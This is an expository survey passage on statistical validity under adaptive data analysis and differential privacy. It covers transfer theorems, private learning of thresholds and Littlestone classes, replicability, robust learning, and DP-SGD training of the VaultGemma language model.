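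The proven guarantee needs much more data than this. For all 10,000 answers to be within 0.1 of the truth with 95 per cent probability, the theorem requires about 2 million holdout records, even with a budget of one failure. The theorem is valuable for how the number of permitted uses grows with the size of the holdout set. Hardt (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, explains that this number grows roughly as the square of the number of holdout records, n. Only failed queries count towards the limit, and the number that pass can be exponential in n.

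### Why uniform stability is not enough

Replacing one record changes an exact average by at most 1/n, so a mechanism that returns exact averages is very stable. Yet a single answer can reveal the whole dataset. For example, an analyst querying a dataset of ten records can number all the possible records 1, 2, 3 and so on, and ask for the average of a function that assigns 11^−j to possible record j. When ten times the answer is written in base 11, the jth digit after the point is the number of times that possible record j occurs in the dataset. The analyst can then ask what share of records match one in the dataset. This share is 1 in the dataset but close to 0 in the population if there are many possible records.

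Rounding alone does not solve the problem. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014) point out in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* that approximate averages from a number of queries proportional to n are enough to reconstruct nearly all of a dataset. Post-processing does not preserve uniform stability, so uniform stability places no limit on what someone can compute from a model and ask next.

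DP has the two properties that an adaptive analysis needs, closure under post-processing and adaptive composition. The analyst's next query is post-processing of earlier private answers, so it is private too. Adaptive composition extends the privacy guarantee to the whole exchange, with a total ε that grows roughly as √k for k queries.

### From the sample to the population

If a DP algorithm examines a random sample and outputs a query, the query's expected averages on the sample and in the population differ by at most e^ε − 1 + δ. The proof swaps a sample record for a fresh one, as in the earlier argument that stability limits the generalisation gap. An analyst needs more than this, because all k answers should be accurate with high probability. Bassily, Nissim and colleagues (2015), in *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis*, prove such a result, known as the transfer theorem.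 Suppose that a mechanism answers k adaptive queries and that

- on every dataset, all its answers are within α of the sample averages, except with probability αβ, and
- the whole exchange with the analyst satisfies (α, αβ)-DP.

If the data are independent draws from a population, all the answers are within a constant multiple of α of the corresponding population averages, except with probability of order β.

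The proof uses a second algorithm, the monitor, which runs the mechanism and the analyst on about 1/β independent samples. Across the runs, it picks the answer furthest from its query's population average and outputs that query and the number of the sample. The monitor can use the true population averages because it exists only in the proof. Using them counts as post-processing, and replacing one record affects only one run, so the monitor is as private as the mechanism.

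Suppose the theorem were false and each run had a bad answer with probability above β. With 1/β runs, the monitor would find a bad answer at least half the time. The mechanism's answers are close to the sample averages, so the query the monitor selects would have very different averages on its own sample and in the population. But because the monitor is private, the expected difference is at most of order e^ε − 1 + δ/β, which is too small. This contradiction proves the theorem.

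The argument depends on DP bounding probability ratios. The monitor chooses one of 1/β samples, and the probabilities of choosing each add up to 1. Multiplying each probability by at most e^ε multiplies their sum by at most e^ε, while an additive error of δ in each adds up to δ/β. A condition that bounded only differences in probability would therefore lose a factor of 1/β.

### How the sample must grow with the number of questions

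To answer k queries with a total ε of about α, a mechanism can use an ε of about α/√k for each. The noise is then about √k/(αn), and keeping it below α requires n to be about √k/α². Bassily and colleagues obtained this bound, which improves on the √k/α^2.5 of the 2014 paper. The table compares methods for α = 0.05, leaving out constants. The last row assumes that each record has 100 yes-or-no attributes, so there are |X| = 2^100 possible records.

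| Method | Records needed | k = 10,000 | k = 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries fixed in advance, exact averages | (ln k)/α² | 3,700 | 7,400 |
| Adaptive queries, exact averages | k/α² | 4 million | 40 billion |
| Adaptive queries, separate data for each | k(ln k)/α² | 37 million | 740 billion |
| Adaptive queries, independent noise | √k/α² | 40,000 | 4 million |
| Adaptive queries, private multiplicative weights | √(ln\|X\|)·(ln k)/α³ | 610,000 | 1.2 million |

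Private multiplicative weights maintains an estimated distribution over all possible records and corrects it when it gives a wrong answer. Its running time is therefore proportional to the number of possible records, |X|, which makes it impractical here. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient mechanism can answer many more than n² adaptive queries, so adding noise is close to the best efficient method.

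The required sample is smaller when the analysis has few rounds. In the experiment above, the analyst asked for all the correlations first and then tested one classifier, so there were two rounds. Smith describes a mechanism that needs about r(ln k)/α² records for r rounds, or 7,400 in this case. The mechanism does not require the start of each round to be marked.

Lyu and Talwar (2024), in *Fingerprinting Codes Meet Geometry*, prove that the last row of the table is optimal up to a factor of ln(1/α) for any algorithm whose answers are accurate on both the sample and the population. But the answers only need to be accurate on the population, and their lower bound for this weaker requirement is smaller by a factor of 1/α. Nobody knows whether an algorithm that ignores accuracy on the sample could close that gap.

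### How much reuse misleads in practice

These bounds hold even if the analyst is trying to overfit. In 2014, Dwork and colleagues saw clear evidence of harm in Kaggle's machine-learning competitions, where scores on the reused test set were often noticeably better than final scores on unused data. Later, larger studies found less of a problem. In 2019, Roelofs and colleagues examined about a hundred Kaggle competitions and, according to *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021), found little evidence of substantial overfitting. The fresh test sets came from the same distribution as the reused ones, so a change in distribution would not explain a gap between the scores.

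The evidence from image classification is harder to interpret. When researchers tested well-known models on newly collected images, the error was higher by as much as 10–15 per cent. But *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) notes that the ranking of the ImageNet models hardly changed, even though thousands of papers had used the old test set. Reuse may have done little harm to comparisons between models, and the error may have been higher only because the new images were harder.

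Ordinary model selection is also much less harmful than the attacks in the theory. Suppose a team tests 1,000 models, all with a true accuracy of 90 per cent, on the same 10,000 examples and keeps the best. If the models' errors are independent, the winning score will overstate the model's accuracy by about one percentage point, and by less if the models make similar mistakes. The risk is greater with smaller validation sets. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) finds no overfitting of this kind in about 60 per cent of the searches for the best training settings that it analyses, and some in the rest.

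### Weaker conditions and an exact one

Since DP was designed for privacy, it may demand more than valid statistics require. For example, the mechanism that publishes one of n records at random gives the person whose record it publishes no privacy, but a query aimed at that record can overfit by only about 1/n. The mechanism limits how much the probability of any event can change when one record changes, a property that Bassily and colleagues call total variation stability. They also study KL stability, which bounds the average logarithm of the probability ratio instead of its maximum. Both properties still hold after post-processing. Over k queries, the stability parameter grows in proportion to k for total variation and to √k for KL. But the guarantees are weaker than under DP, because they limit the average error and leave large errors more likely.

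A mechanism can also prevent overfitting by revealing very few bits, without adding noise. In the SparseValidate algorithm of Dwork and colleagues (2015), the analyst learns only whether each check passed. With 10,000 holdout records, the average for a fixed query is off by more than 0.05 with probability at most 2e^−50. If the analyst makes 1,000 checks and stops after five failures, there are fewer than 10^15 possible sequences of results, so the analyst could reach fewer than 10^15 different queries at any step. Multiplying 2e^−50 by 10^15 queries and 1,000 checks shows that the chance of any average being off by more than 0.05 is below 1 in 2,000.

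DP-based methods also require queries with bounded sensitivity, and the transfer theorem requires independent records. *Typical Stability* (Bassily and Freund, 2016) drops both requirements. Except with probability ν over the draw of the dataset, the output distribution must be close, in the sense of DP, to one that depends only on the population. The noise must therefore hide which typical dataset the analyst has, not just one record. If a statistic is within *a* of its expected value with probability 1 − ν, Laplace noise of scale *a*/η keeps the two distributions within a factor of e^η of each other for typical datasets. For the mean of 10,000 normal records with variance 1, with η = 1 and ν = 10⁻⁶, the scale is about 0.05. The ordinary Laplace mechanism could not release this mean without clipping. However, the typical stability guarantee holds only for the assumed family of populations,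 and it does not protect people in an atypical dataset.

Ligett and Shenfeld (2020), in *A necessary and sufficient stability notion for adaptive generalization*, identify the exact condition for queries of the kind considered here. Let D(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen record of the sample equals x, and D(x|r) the same probability once the analyst has seen the answer r. The stability loss of r is

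ℓ(r) = Σ (D(x|r) − D(x)), summed over every x that r makes more likely.

For example, if the records are fair coin tosses and the answer is that 51 per cent came up heads, the loss is 0.01. Given r, a query φ has an expected sample average of Σ D(x|r)φ(x) and a population average of Σ D(x)φ(x). The gap between these averages is largest when φ equals 1 for exactly those x that are more likely given r, and it then equals ℓ(r). The loss is therefore the largest expected amount by which the analyst's next query can overfit.

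An algorithm has local statistical stability with parameters ε and δ if, for every set R of answers,

Pr[R]·(ℓ(R) − ε) ≤ δ,

where ℓ(R) is the average loss over R. The probability of a loss above 2ε is then less than δ/ε. Ligett and Shenfeld prove that, for mechanisms that are accurate on the sample, this condition is both necessary and sufficient for accuracy on the population under adaptive queries. The only qualification is that the proof of necessity uses one additional query. Both DP and typical stability imply the condition, but an algorithm can satisfy it without being private. The exact share of heads in 10,000 tosses, for instance, has a loss above 0.01 in only about 5 per cent of samples. DP is nevertheless easier to use when designing a mechanism, because local statistical stability depends on the population. Its composition theorem also requires each step to be stable for every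 distribution that the earlier answers might leave.

### Protecting an algorithm's random bits

The same reasoning applies when the secret is an algorithm's own randomness. A streaming algorithm summarises a long sequence of items using little memory, for example to monitor internet traffic. One such algorithm, the AMS sketch, estimates the sum of the squared item counts. It assigns each item i a random sign s_i and stores only the sum of s_i·x_i, where x_i is the item's count. The expected square of this stored sum equals the sum of the squared counts as long as the counts do not depend on the signs.

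An adversary who sees the estimates can discover the signs. After one copy each of items 1 and 2, the estimate is 4 if their signs agree and 0 if they differ. The adversary can then remove item 2 and test item 3 in the same way. Once the adversary knows 1,000 signs, they can set each item's count to 1 or −1 to match its sign, which produces an estimate of 1,000,000 when the true value is 1,000. Inputs can also depend on earlier estimates without an adversary, for instance if a network reroutes its traffic in response to them.

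A simple defence is to run many copies of the algorithm and discard each one after it has revealed a new estimate. The number of copies is then the flip number λ, the largest number of times that the true value can change by more than the permitted error. Hassidim, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarially Robust Streaming Algorithms via Differential Privacy*, reduce this to about √λ copies, apart from logarithmic factors, by reusing them:

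1. Give each copy its own random string and feed the whole stream to all of them.
2. Repeat the last published estimate for as long as a noisy count indicates that most copies still agree with it.
3. When too many disagree, publish a private median of their current estimates. Allow at most λ such updates.

The random strings correspond to the dataset, and step 2 uses the same kind of test as Thresholdout. The adversary uses private answers to construct a query about the strings, namely whether a copy with a given string is accurate on the current stream. Each copy is accurate with probability at least 0.9 on a stream fixed in advance. With ε = 0.01, the generalisation theorem that Hassidim and colleagues use keeps the share of accurate copies within 0.1 of that probability, so at least 80 per cent are accurate, and so is a median of the copies' estimates. The λ updates compose to a total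 ε proportional to √λ, so √λ copies are enough, or about 1,000 for λ = 1,000,000.

If items can only be added, λ is small. For example, the number of distinct items in a stream of a billion can grow by 10 per cent only about 220 times. *The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms* describes newer methods for this case that need almost no extra memory for a given accuracy. With deletions, λ can be as large as the length of the stream, and even improved versions of the private method need memory that grows as a power of that length. Sketches that store only linear combinations of the counts, as AMS does, need polynomial memory against an adaptive adversary. It is not yet known whether non-linear sketches could do better.

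## Learning a threshold: which tasks each guarantee permits

With enough data, a differentially private mechanism can answer an adaptive analyst's questions accurately. But some tasks that can be learned from a few dozen examples without differential privacy can't be learned with it from any amount of data. The simplest such task is finding a cut-off on a line.

Suppose a blood test has N possible results, and patients have label 1 if their result is at or below an unknown cut-off and label 0 if it is above. A classifier of this form is a threshold. The learner receives a sample of n labelled examples from an unknown distribution and outputs a classifier. It succeeds if, for every distribution and cut-off, at least 95 per cent of samples produce a classifier that mislabels at most 10 per cent of new patients.

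Without other constraints, the learner can use the largest result with label 1 as its cut-off. It then errs only on results between this cut-off and the true one. These make up more than 10 per cent of patients only if none of the n examples falls in the 10 per cent just below the true cut-off, which happens with probability 0.9^n. With 29 examples this probability is below 0.05, whatever the value of N, even if the line is infinite. But the learner publishes one patient's exact result, so it is not private.

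### From log N to log* N

Under pure DP, the exponential mechanism can choose among the N cut-offs, scoring each by the number of training examples it labels correctly. In 95 per cent of runs, the chosen cut-off makes at most (2/ε)·ln(N/0.05) more mistakes than the best one. For N = 2^64 and ε = 1, this bound is 95 mistakes, so about 950 examples keep the training error below 10 per cent.

Under pure DP, the sample size n must grow at least in proportion to log N. For each cut-off t, consider a population with half its patients at t and half at the next possible result. Every other cut-off mislabels half of them, so a successful learner must output t with probability at least one half on some dataset from this population. The group-privacy argument that Chaudhuri and Hsu used for estimation over a wide range then shows that n is at least ln(N/2)/ε. This argument covers proper learners, which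 must output a classifier from the class being learned, here a threshold. *Õptimal Differentially Private Learning of Thresholds and Quasi-Concave Optimization* (Cohen, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) credits Feldman and Xiao with extending the bound to improper learners, which may output any classifier.

Under approximate DP, where δ is positive but small, the number of examples grows only with log* N. Log* N is the number of times one must take the base-2 logarithm of N before the result is at most 1. For N = 2^64, the successive logarithms are 64, 6, 2.6, 1.4 and 0.5, so log* N is 5, while log N is 64. Log* N is still 5 for N = 2^65,536, a number with almost 20,000 digits.

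Researchers reached this rate in stages. Leaving out smaller factors, successive algorithms needed 8^(log* N), 2^(log* N), (log* N)^1.5 and finally log* N examples, or 32,768, 32, 11 and 5 for N = 2^64. Cohen and colleagues obtained the last rate by analysing a procedure that cuts the sorted data into slices and runs a private step on each. With fixed slice sizes, deleting the smallest record would shift every later slice by one record, and each step could add to the total ε. They therefore add noise of order 1/ε to the size of each slice. This noise can offset the shift, so that the remaining slices are the same as before the deletion and the total ε does not grow with the number of slices.

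*Differentially Private Release and Learning of Threshold Functions* (2015) had already proved that proper learners need at least about log* N examples. Alon, Livni and colleagues (2018), in *Private PAC learning implies finite Littlestone dimension*, extended this to improper learners, in two steps:

1. By Ramsey's theorem, which guarantees regular patterns in large enough structures, any learner behaves uniformly on some subset of k points. There, the probability that its classifier gives a new point label 1 depends almost entirely on how many examples lie below that point.
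2. Along this subset, the probability must fall from above 2/3 to below 1/3 over at most n examples, so it falls by at least 1/(3n) at one of them. If that example moves, the drop moves with it. The possible positions therefore produce about k output distributions, each of which marks where the example is, although privacy requires every pair of them to be close. Only about 2^(n²) such distributions can exist, ignoring logarithms in the exponent.

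The first step reduces N to k by taking roughly n successive logarithms, so n must be at least of order log* N. On an infinite line, k can be arbitrarily large, so private learning is impossible.

The impossibility depends on δ being small. *Statistical Indistinguishability of Learning Algorithms* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2023) points out that a learner can be stable in a weaker sense by using only a small random part of its data. If the learner above uses a random 29 of 29,000 records, it succeeds even on an infinite line and satisfies DP with ε = 0 and δ = 0.001. But like publishing a random record, this gives no meaningful protection.

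For a single measurement, rounding to 64 bits avoids the impossibility with almost no downside. Assuming that the data lie far enough from the decision boundary can also help. Alon and colleagues note that private algorithms can then learn linear classifiers in many dimensions.

### Littlestone dimension

Whether a class of classifiers is learnable without privacy depends on its VC dimension, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. For thresholds this is 1, because no threshold gives label 0 to a lower point and label 1 to a higher one. Under approximate DP, learnability depends on the Littlestone dimension, the number of mistakes that an opponent can force on the best possible learner in a guessing game. In each round the opponent names a point, the learner guesses its label, and the opponent announces the correct one. The opponent need not choose a classifier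 in advance, but some classifier in the class must fit all the labels announced so far.

For thresholds on 2^64 points, the opponent can always ask about the midpoint of the range where the cut-off may still lie and declare the learner's guess wrong. Each round halves the range, so the Littlestone dimension is 64. On an infinite line, the dimension is infinite.

A class is learnable under approximate DP exactly when its Littlestone dimension is finite. Alon and colleagues proved that finiteness is necessary. A theorem from mathematical logic implies that a class of dimension d contains about log d thresholds, so learning it privately takes at least about log* d examples. Bun, Livni and Moran (2020) proved in *An Equivalence Between Private Classification and Online Prediction* that finiteness is also sufficient. Pure DP is more restrictive, since some classes of Littlestone dimension 2 are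 not learnable under it.

The proof of sufficiency uses global stability. A learner is globally stable with parameter η if it outputs one particular classifier with probability at least η when the whole sample is drawn afresh, rather than when only one record changes. If the learner always fits its training data perfectly, that classifier must be accurate. A classifier with error α fits a random sample of n records with probability at most e^(−αn). This one must fit with probability at least η, so α is at most ln(1/η)/n. For η = 0.01 and n = 1,000, the error is below 0.5 per cent.

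To construct such a learner, Bun and colleagues start from the best strategy in the guessing game, which makes at most d mistakes. If it has made d mistakes on a sample, it must have identified the true classifier, since otherwise the opponent could force another mistake. If it usually makes fewer, the algorithm runs it on two samples and finds a point where the two resulting classifiers disagree. It picks a label at random and adds the labelled point to the sample whose classifier predicted the other label, which forces an extra mistake. The algorithm repeats this in a knockout tournament, which brings the number of mistakes up to d unless the same classifier has already begun to recur. Each random label is correct half the time, and the tournament may need about 2^d correct labels, so the guaranteed η is only 1/2,048 for d = 3 and about 2 × 10⁻¹¹ for d = 5.

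To obtain privacy, Bun and colleagues run the stable learner on somewhat more than 1/η separate samples, count how often it outputs each classifier, and add noise to the counts. Publishing only the classifiers with high noisy counts is private because a classifier that depends on a single record rarely has a high enough count. The exponential mechanism then picks an accurate classifier from those published.

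### How many examples a given dimension requires

The number of examples the tournament needs is doubly exponential in d. Later algorithms reduced this to about d^6 and then d^5. *Nearly Linear Private Learning of Littlestone Classes* (Moran and Yan, 2026) reduced it further to d log d. Its method extends the exponential mechanism to candidates that depend on the data.

Suppose a vector has label 1 exactly when it lies in an unknown subspace of dimension at most d. The candidates are the subspaces spanned by subsets of the label-1 examples. A candidate's score is the number of these examples it contains, plus a bonus that is larger for smaller subspaces. Removing one example eliminates a candidate V if the remaining examples in V no longer span it. But those remaining examples span a candidate with one dimension fewer, and the bonus makes this candidate 8/δ times as likely as V. The candidates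 that one removal can eliminate therefore have a total probability below δ, which approximate DP allows.

For thresholds, d log d greatly overstates the number of examples needed, because their dimension d is 64 when log* N is 5. Several researchers had conjectured that a number polynomial in the VC dimension and log* d is always enough. Stemmer and Tsfadia (2026) disproved this in *Refuting the Log-Star Conjecture for Private Learning* by constructing classes with VC dimension 2 that need at least on the order of d log d examples, which matches Moran and Yan's upper bound.

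In the construction, each example comes from one of d − 2 levels of a hidden sequence of nested sets and specifies the set at that level. Anyone with an accurate classifier can find an element of the largest set. Without privacy, finding one is easy, because every element of a set specified by an example also belongs to the largest set. But if an algorithm sees no examples from a level, (d − 1)^4 sets are equally likely there, and the algorithm has almost no chance of outputting an element that first appears at that level. By group privacy with ε = 1, k examples from the level raise this chance by a factor of at most about e^k. The algorithm must succeed at some level with a probability of order 1/d, so k must be of order log d. Because the levels are equally common in the data, the algorithm needs a total of order d log d examples.

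### Replicability and perfect generalisation

Global stability asks for the same output with only a small probability. Replicability asks for it almost always, but lets the two runs share their random bits. An algorithm A is ρ-replicable if, for every population,

Pr[A(S₁; r) = A(S₂; r)] ≥ 1 − ρ,

where S₁ and S₂ are independent samples and r is the shared random string. The aim is that a second research team can confirm a published result on its own data.

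For example, suppose two teams estimate the same proportion as 0.512 and 0.518. If both round to a grid with spacing 0.1 whose position depends on r, their answers differ only if a rounding boundary falls between the two estimates, which has probability 0.06. If the boundaries were fixed and the true proportion lay on one of them, the teams would get different answers about half the time.

Perfect generalisation requires Bassily and Freund's typical stability, under which the output distribution hardly depends on which typical sample the algorithm receives, for every population of independent records. Kalavasis and colleagues note that conditions of this kind depend only on the output distribution for each dataset, whereas replicability also depends on how the program uses its random bits r. For example, two programs can both output a fair coin toss. One returns the first bit of r and is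 perfectly replicable. The other flips that bit whenever the sum of the data is odd, so two runs with the same r may agree only half the time.

*Stability is Stable* (Bun, Gaboardi and colleagues, 2023) gives explicit conversions between these properties and approximate DP. To make a replicable algorithm private, one runs it with the same random bits on about ln(1/δ)/ε separate samples. Most runs return the same output, which a private selection rule can then publish. With ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, this takes about 14 times as much data, ignoring constants.

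The opposite conversion, from privacy to replicability, increases the sample size from n to about n². Group privacy doesn't help because two fresh samples of size m can differ in every record. But for typical random samples, an ε of about 1/√m is small enough to give perfect generalisation. Running the private algorithm on n randomly chosen records out of m reduces ε to about n/m, which equals 1/√m when m = n². Bun and colleagues then use correlated sampling to turn perfect generalisation into replicability. Shared random bits generate a long list of random candidates, each with a random height, and each run returns the first candidate whose height is below the probability the run assigns to it. Two runs with nearly identical output distributions almost always return the same candidate. This construction requires a finite number of possible outputs.

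The quadratic increase is sometimes unavoidable. Ignoring constant and additional logarithmic factors, estimating the biases of d coins takes about log d samples without any of these guarantees, √d under DP, and d under replicability or perfect generalisation. For d = 10,000, these are about 9, 100 and 10,000.

Correlated sampling can also be very slow, because a run may have to go through a huge number of candidates. Bun and colleagues use cryptography to show that no conversion from private to replicable algorithms can always be fast. Suppose that every record is an encryption of the same secret bit under one public key, and that the task is to output any encryption of that bit. Anyone can re-encrypt a record, turning it into a random new encryption of the same bit, without knowing the bit. A private algorithm can essentially pick a record at random and re-encrypt it. A fast replicable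 algorithm would break the encryption. An attacker could run it on many encryptions of 0, then on many encryptions of 1 with the same random bits, and note the two outputs. The attacker could then re-encrypt an intercepted message many times and run the algorithm on the results, again with the same random bits. The output would be one of the two already noted, which would reveal the bit. Such a separation requires some cryptographic assumption, because correlated sampling would always be fast if one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert, did not exist.

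Some tasks that are difficult for simpler methods fall outside the separation. *Computationally Efficient Replicable Learning of Parities and Applications* (Noivirt, Sorrell and Tsfadia, 2026) gives the first fast replicable learner for parity functions on arbitrary distributions, provided the labels contain no errors. Algorithms that use the data only through approximate averages cannot learn these functions efficiently. The new learner gives each candidate subspace a count and keeps the subspaces whose counts exceed a random threshold shared by both runs. The counts from two samples are so close that the threshold rarely falls between them. Replicability can still require extra data. *The Sample Complexity of Replicable Realizable PAC Learning* (Larsen, Mathiasen and colleagues, 2026) shows that for some finite classes H, replicable learning needs about (log|H|)^(3/2) examples, compared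 with log|H| for ordinary learning.

Like private learning, replicable learning requires a finite Littlestone dimension, so it is also impossible for thresholds on an infinite line. Three weaker requirements avoid this condition:

- Beimel, Nissim and Stemmer (2014), in *Private Learning and Sanitization*, show that protecting only the labels costs no more than a constant factor over ordinary learning.
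- An algorithm can keep its classifier secret and release only private predictions. According to *Private Learning of Littlestone Classes, Revisited* (2025), one such method needs a number of examples that grows with the square of the VC dimension, under an assumption about the distribution.
- *Approximate Replicability in Learning* (2025) studies a "pointwise" form of replicability. Larsen and colleagues report that the number of examples it requires is linear in the VC dimension when the labels contain no errors.

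### Learning to resist altered test inputs

Thresholds remain easy to learn when the classifier must be robust at test time. Suppose an adversary may shift each new patient's result by up to r, and no patient's true result lies within r of the cut-off. The learner can set its threshold at the largest result with label 1, plus r. The earlier calculation still applies, so 29 examples are enough even on an infinite line.

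For a general class, let U(x) be the set of inputs that the adversary may substitute for x. A classifier's robust error is the share of new examples for which it mislabels at least one member of U(x). Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019) proved in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* that every class with finite VC dimension is robustly learnable, whatever the sets U(x). Finite VC dimension is not necessary, however. *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (2025) points out that even a class of infinite VC dimension is trivially learnable if the adversary may replace any input with any other.

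The learner may, however, have to output a classifier outside the class. An example based on the construction of Montasser and colleagues has 3,000 points, all with label 1 and with separate sets U(x). Each classifier in the class labels everything 1 except for one flaw near each of 1,000 points, where it gives an altered input label 0. No two classifiers share a flaw, so the VC dimension is 1. The data come from the 2,000 points where the true classifier has no flaw nearby. After 1,000 examples, at least 2,000 points remain unseen, and the learner cannot tell which of them can occur. If the true classifier is a random member of the class, any classifier the learner chooses from the class has an expected robust error of at least about 25 per cent. But a majority vote of any three different classifiers in the class has no flaws, because at most one of them is wrong on any input.

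Voting works in general. The 2019 algorithm could need a number of examples exponential in the VC dimension d. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, 2026) reduced this to a number linear in d by training classifiers on random resamples of the data and taking their majority vote. *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri, 2026) then proved that robust learning needs no more examples than ordinary learning in the worst case, up to a constant factor, with or without label errors.

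When the labels have no errors, Hanneke and Shaeiri train one classifier on each subset of the m training examples and take a vote. Suppose that for q of the examples, the vote without that example would mislabel some altered version of it. A classifier trained with the example labels this version correctly, so any classifier that mislabels it was trained without the example. If a classifier makes many of the q possible errors, only a small share of the subsets could have produced that pattern of errors. But a class of VC dimension d can produce only about (eq/d)^d patterns. Comparing the two counts shows that q is at most 60d, so the vote's robust error is of order d/m.

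Improper learning does not help private learners in the same way, since the lower bound of Alon and colleagues holds even when the learner may output any classifier. This is because DP restricts how the learner may use its training data, while test-time robustness restricts only the finished classifier. To find a threshold privately, the learner must locate the boundary without revealing which examples lie beside it, and this becomes harder as the number of possible positions grows. A robust learner may use the examples in any way, and the robust threshold learner above even reveals one patient's exact result.

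These theorems concern how many examples a learner needs, and they assume that it can minimise the robust training error exactly, which adversarial training of a neural network only approximates. Montasser also shows that a learner that relies on such a minimiser may have to call it 2^(d+1) − 1 times (2,047 for d = 10), however much data it has.

Robustness can also require more data for particular distributions. Montasser and colleagues cite a mixture of two normal distributions in D dimensions for which ordinary learning needs a constant number of examples and robust learning needs at least about √D/log D. This is consistent with the worst-case result because linear classifiers in D dimensions have VC dimension D + 1, so the general bound for both kinds of learning is proportional to D.

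## A language model trained with differential privacy

The private learners described so far either choose from a known class of simple classifiers or compute an exact minimum. Neither approach is practical for a neural network with a billion weights. Engineers train such networks by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly picks a training example at random and moves the weights a small step in the direction that reduces the loss on it. Under some conditions, SGD is already stable. A modified version, DP-SGD, satisfies differential privacy, and in 2025 Google used it to train the language model VaultGemma.

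### Stability without reaching a minimum

The stability proof for logistic regression compared two exact minimisers. Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015), in *Train faster, generalize better*, instead follow the training itself. They run SGD on two neighbouring datasets of n records, with the same starting weights and the same random choices, and track the distance between the two weight vectors. Suppose that no example's gradient is ever longer than L, and that the gradient changes at a rate of at most s as the weights move. In a step of size a, one of two things happens:

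- With probability 1 − 1/n, both runs draw the same example. If the loss is convex and a is at most 2/s, the step cannot increase the distance. In one dimension, it multiplies the difference between the weights by a number between −1 and 1.
- With probability 1/n, the runs draw the record in which the datasets differ. Each run then moves by at most aL, so the distance grows by at most 2aL.

The expected distance therefore grows by at most 2aL/n per step. Since the loss changes by at most L times the distance between the weights, T steps of sizes a₁, …, a_T give a uniform stability of at most

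(2L²/n)·(a₁ + … + a_T).

With L = 1, n = 10,000 and a step size of 0.01, the bound is 0.02 after one pass through the data and 0.2 after ten. If the loss is strongly convex with constant λ, each step also brings the two runs closer together, and the bound becomes 2L²/(λn) regardless of how long training lasts. For L = 1, this equals the earlier bound for logistic regression.

The loss of a neural network is not convex, so a step on the same example can drive the two runs apart, multiplying their distance by up to 1 + as. Hardt and colleagues limit the damage by using steps that shrink as c/t, where t is the number of the step. The runs stay identical until they first draw the record that differs, which usually takes a long time, and by then the steps are small. For losses between 0 and 1, the resulting bound is of order

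T^(sc/(sc+1))/n.

The bound is very sensitive to s. For 100,000 steps on 10,000 records, with L = 1 and c = 0.1, the full formula gives 0.03 if s = 10, but 3 if s = 90, which is vacuous. For a large network, both L and s are usually unknown. Hardt and colleagues point out that engineers often clip long gradients anyway, which enforces a value of L, but clipping does not control s.

### DP-SGD

DP-SGD combines clipping with noise. Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, who trace it to papers from 2013 and 2016, call it the standard algorithm for training with DP. It works as follows:

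1. Put each record in the current batch independently with a small probability q.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss on each record in the batch, and shrink any gradient longer than C to length C.
3. Add up these gradients, add normal noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate, and divide by the expected batch size.
4. Use the result to update the weights, and return to step 1.
5. After the last update, calculate the total ε and δ from q, σ and the number of steps.

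Adding or removing a record changes the sum in step 3 by at most C, whatever the loss function. Clipping replaces an assumption about the loss with a bound that the algorithm enforces. Given this bound, adding noise through the Gaussian mechanism makes the sum differentially private. But clipping distorts the average gradient, because an unusual example with a gradient of length 10C has only a tenth of the influence it would have without clipping.

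The privacy proof assumes that the attacker sees the noisy gradient from every step. The attacker can therefore compute the weights at the start of each step, so only the new noisy gradient can reveal anything more. Adaptive composition then bounds the total privacy loss over all steps. Because the proof does not track how two runs drift apart, the loss function need not be convex or smooth. Step 4 is post-processing, so it can use any optimiser.

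Random sampling greatly reduces the noise needed, because a given record is absent from most batches and the attacker does not know which batches contain it.

### VaultGemma

Google's technical report *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a model with 1 billion parameters. Google trained it on the same 13 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) as its Gemma 2 models, after dividing the text into sequences of 1,024 tokens, or very roughly 750 words. The privacy guarantee for a single sequence is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Here, two datasets are neighbours if replacing one sequence in one of them with a blank that contributes nothing produces the other. Replacing one sequence with another takes two such changes, so the bound on ε doubles to 4 under the definition of neighbouring datasets used elsewhere in these sections.

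Training took 100,000 steps with σ = 0.614 and about 518,000 sequences per batch. The training set had roughly 10 billion sequences, so each had about a 1 in 20,000 chance of being in a given batch and was used in about five steps.

The batches had to be this large because the noise affects all billion weights. After division by the batch size, the noise vector is about 0.04C long, while the average clipped gradient is at most C long. With batches of 1,000 and the same σ, the noise would be 19C long, at least 19 times as long as the gradient. The noise also grows with the square root of the number of weights. In Google's announcement of the model, Sinha and McKenna (2025) therefore advise training a much smaller model with much larger batches than one would use without DP.

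The report compares VaultGemma with a recent non-private model of the same size and with GPT-2, which dates from 2019. The scores are percentages.

| Benchmark | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (easy science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (plausible continuations) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| SIQA (social situations) | 46.2 | 49.3 | Not given |
| TriviaQA (factual recall) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

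Google describes this as the level of non-private models from about five years earlier. The comparison with Gemma 3 does not isolate the effect of privacy, because that model also has a newer design and training recipe. But Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, found that VaultGemma was consistently less factually accurate than several Gemma models. They had each model write encyclopedia articles and checked the individual claims. On science topics, 39.5 per cent of VaultGemma's claims were correct, compared with 50.4 per cent for Gemma 3 1B. GPT-2 scored 39.1 per cent, although the articles used for checking were written after it was trained.

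To test for memorisation, Google took about a million samples of the training data, gave the model 50 tokens of each and checked whether it produced the next 50. VaultGemma never did so, even approximately, whereas every non-private Gemma model reproduced some of the samples.

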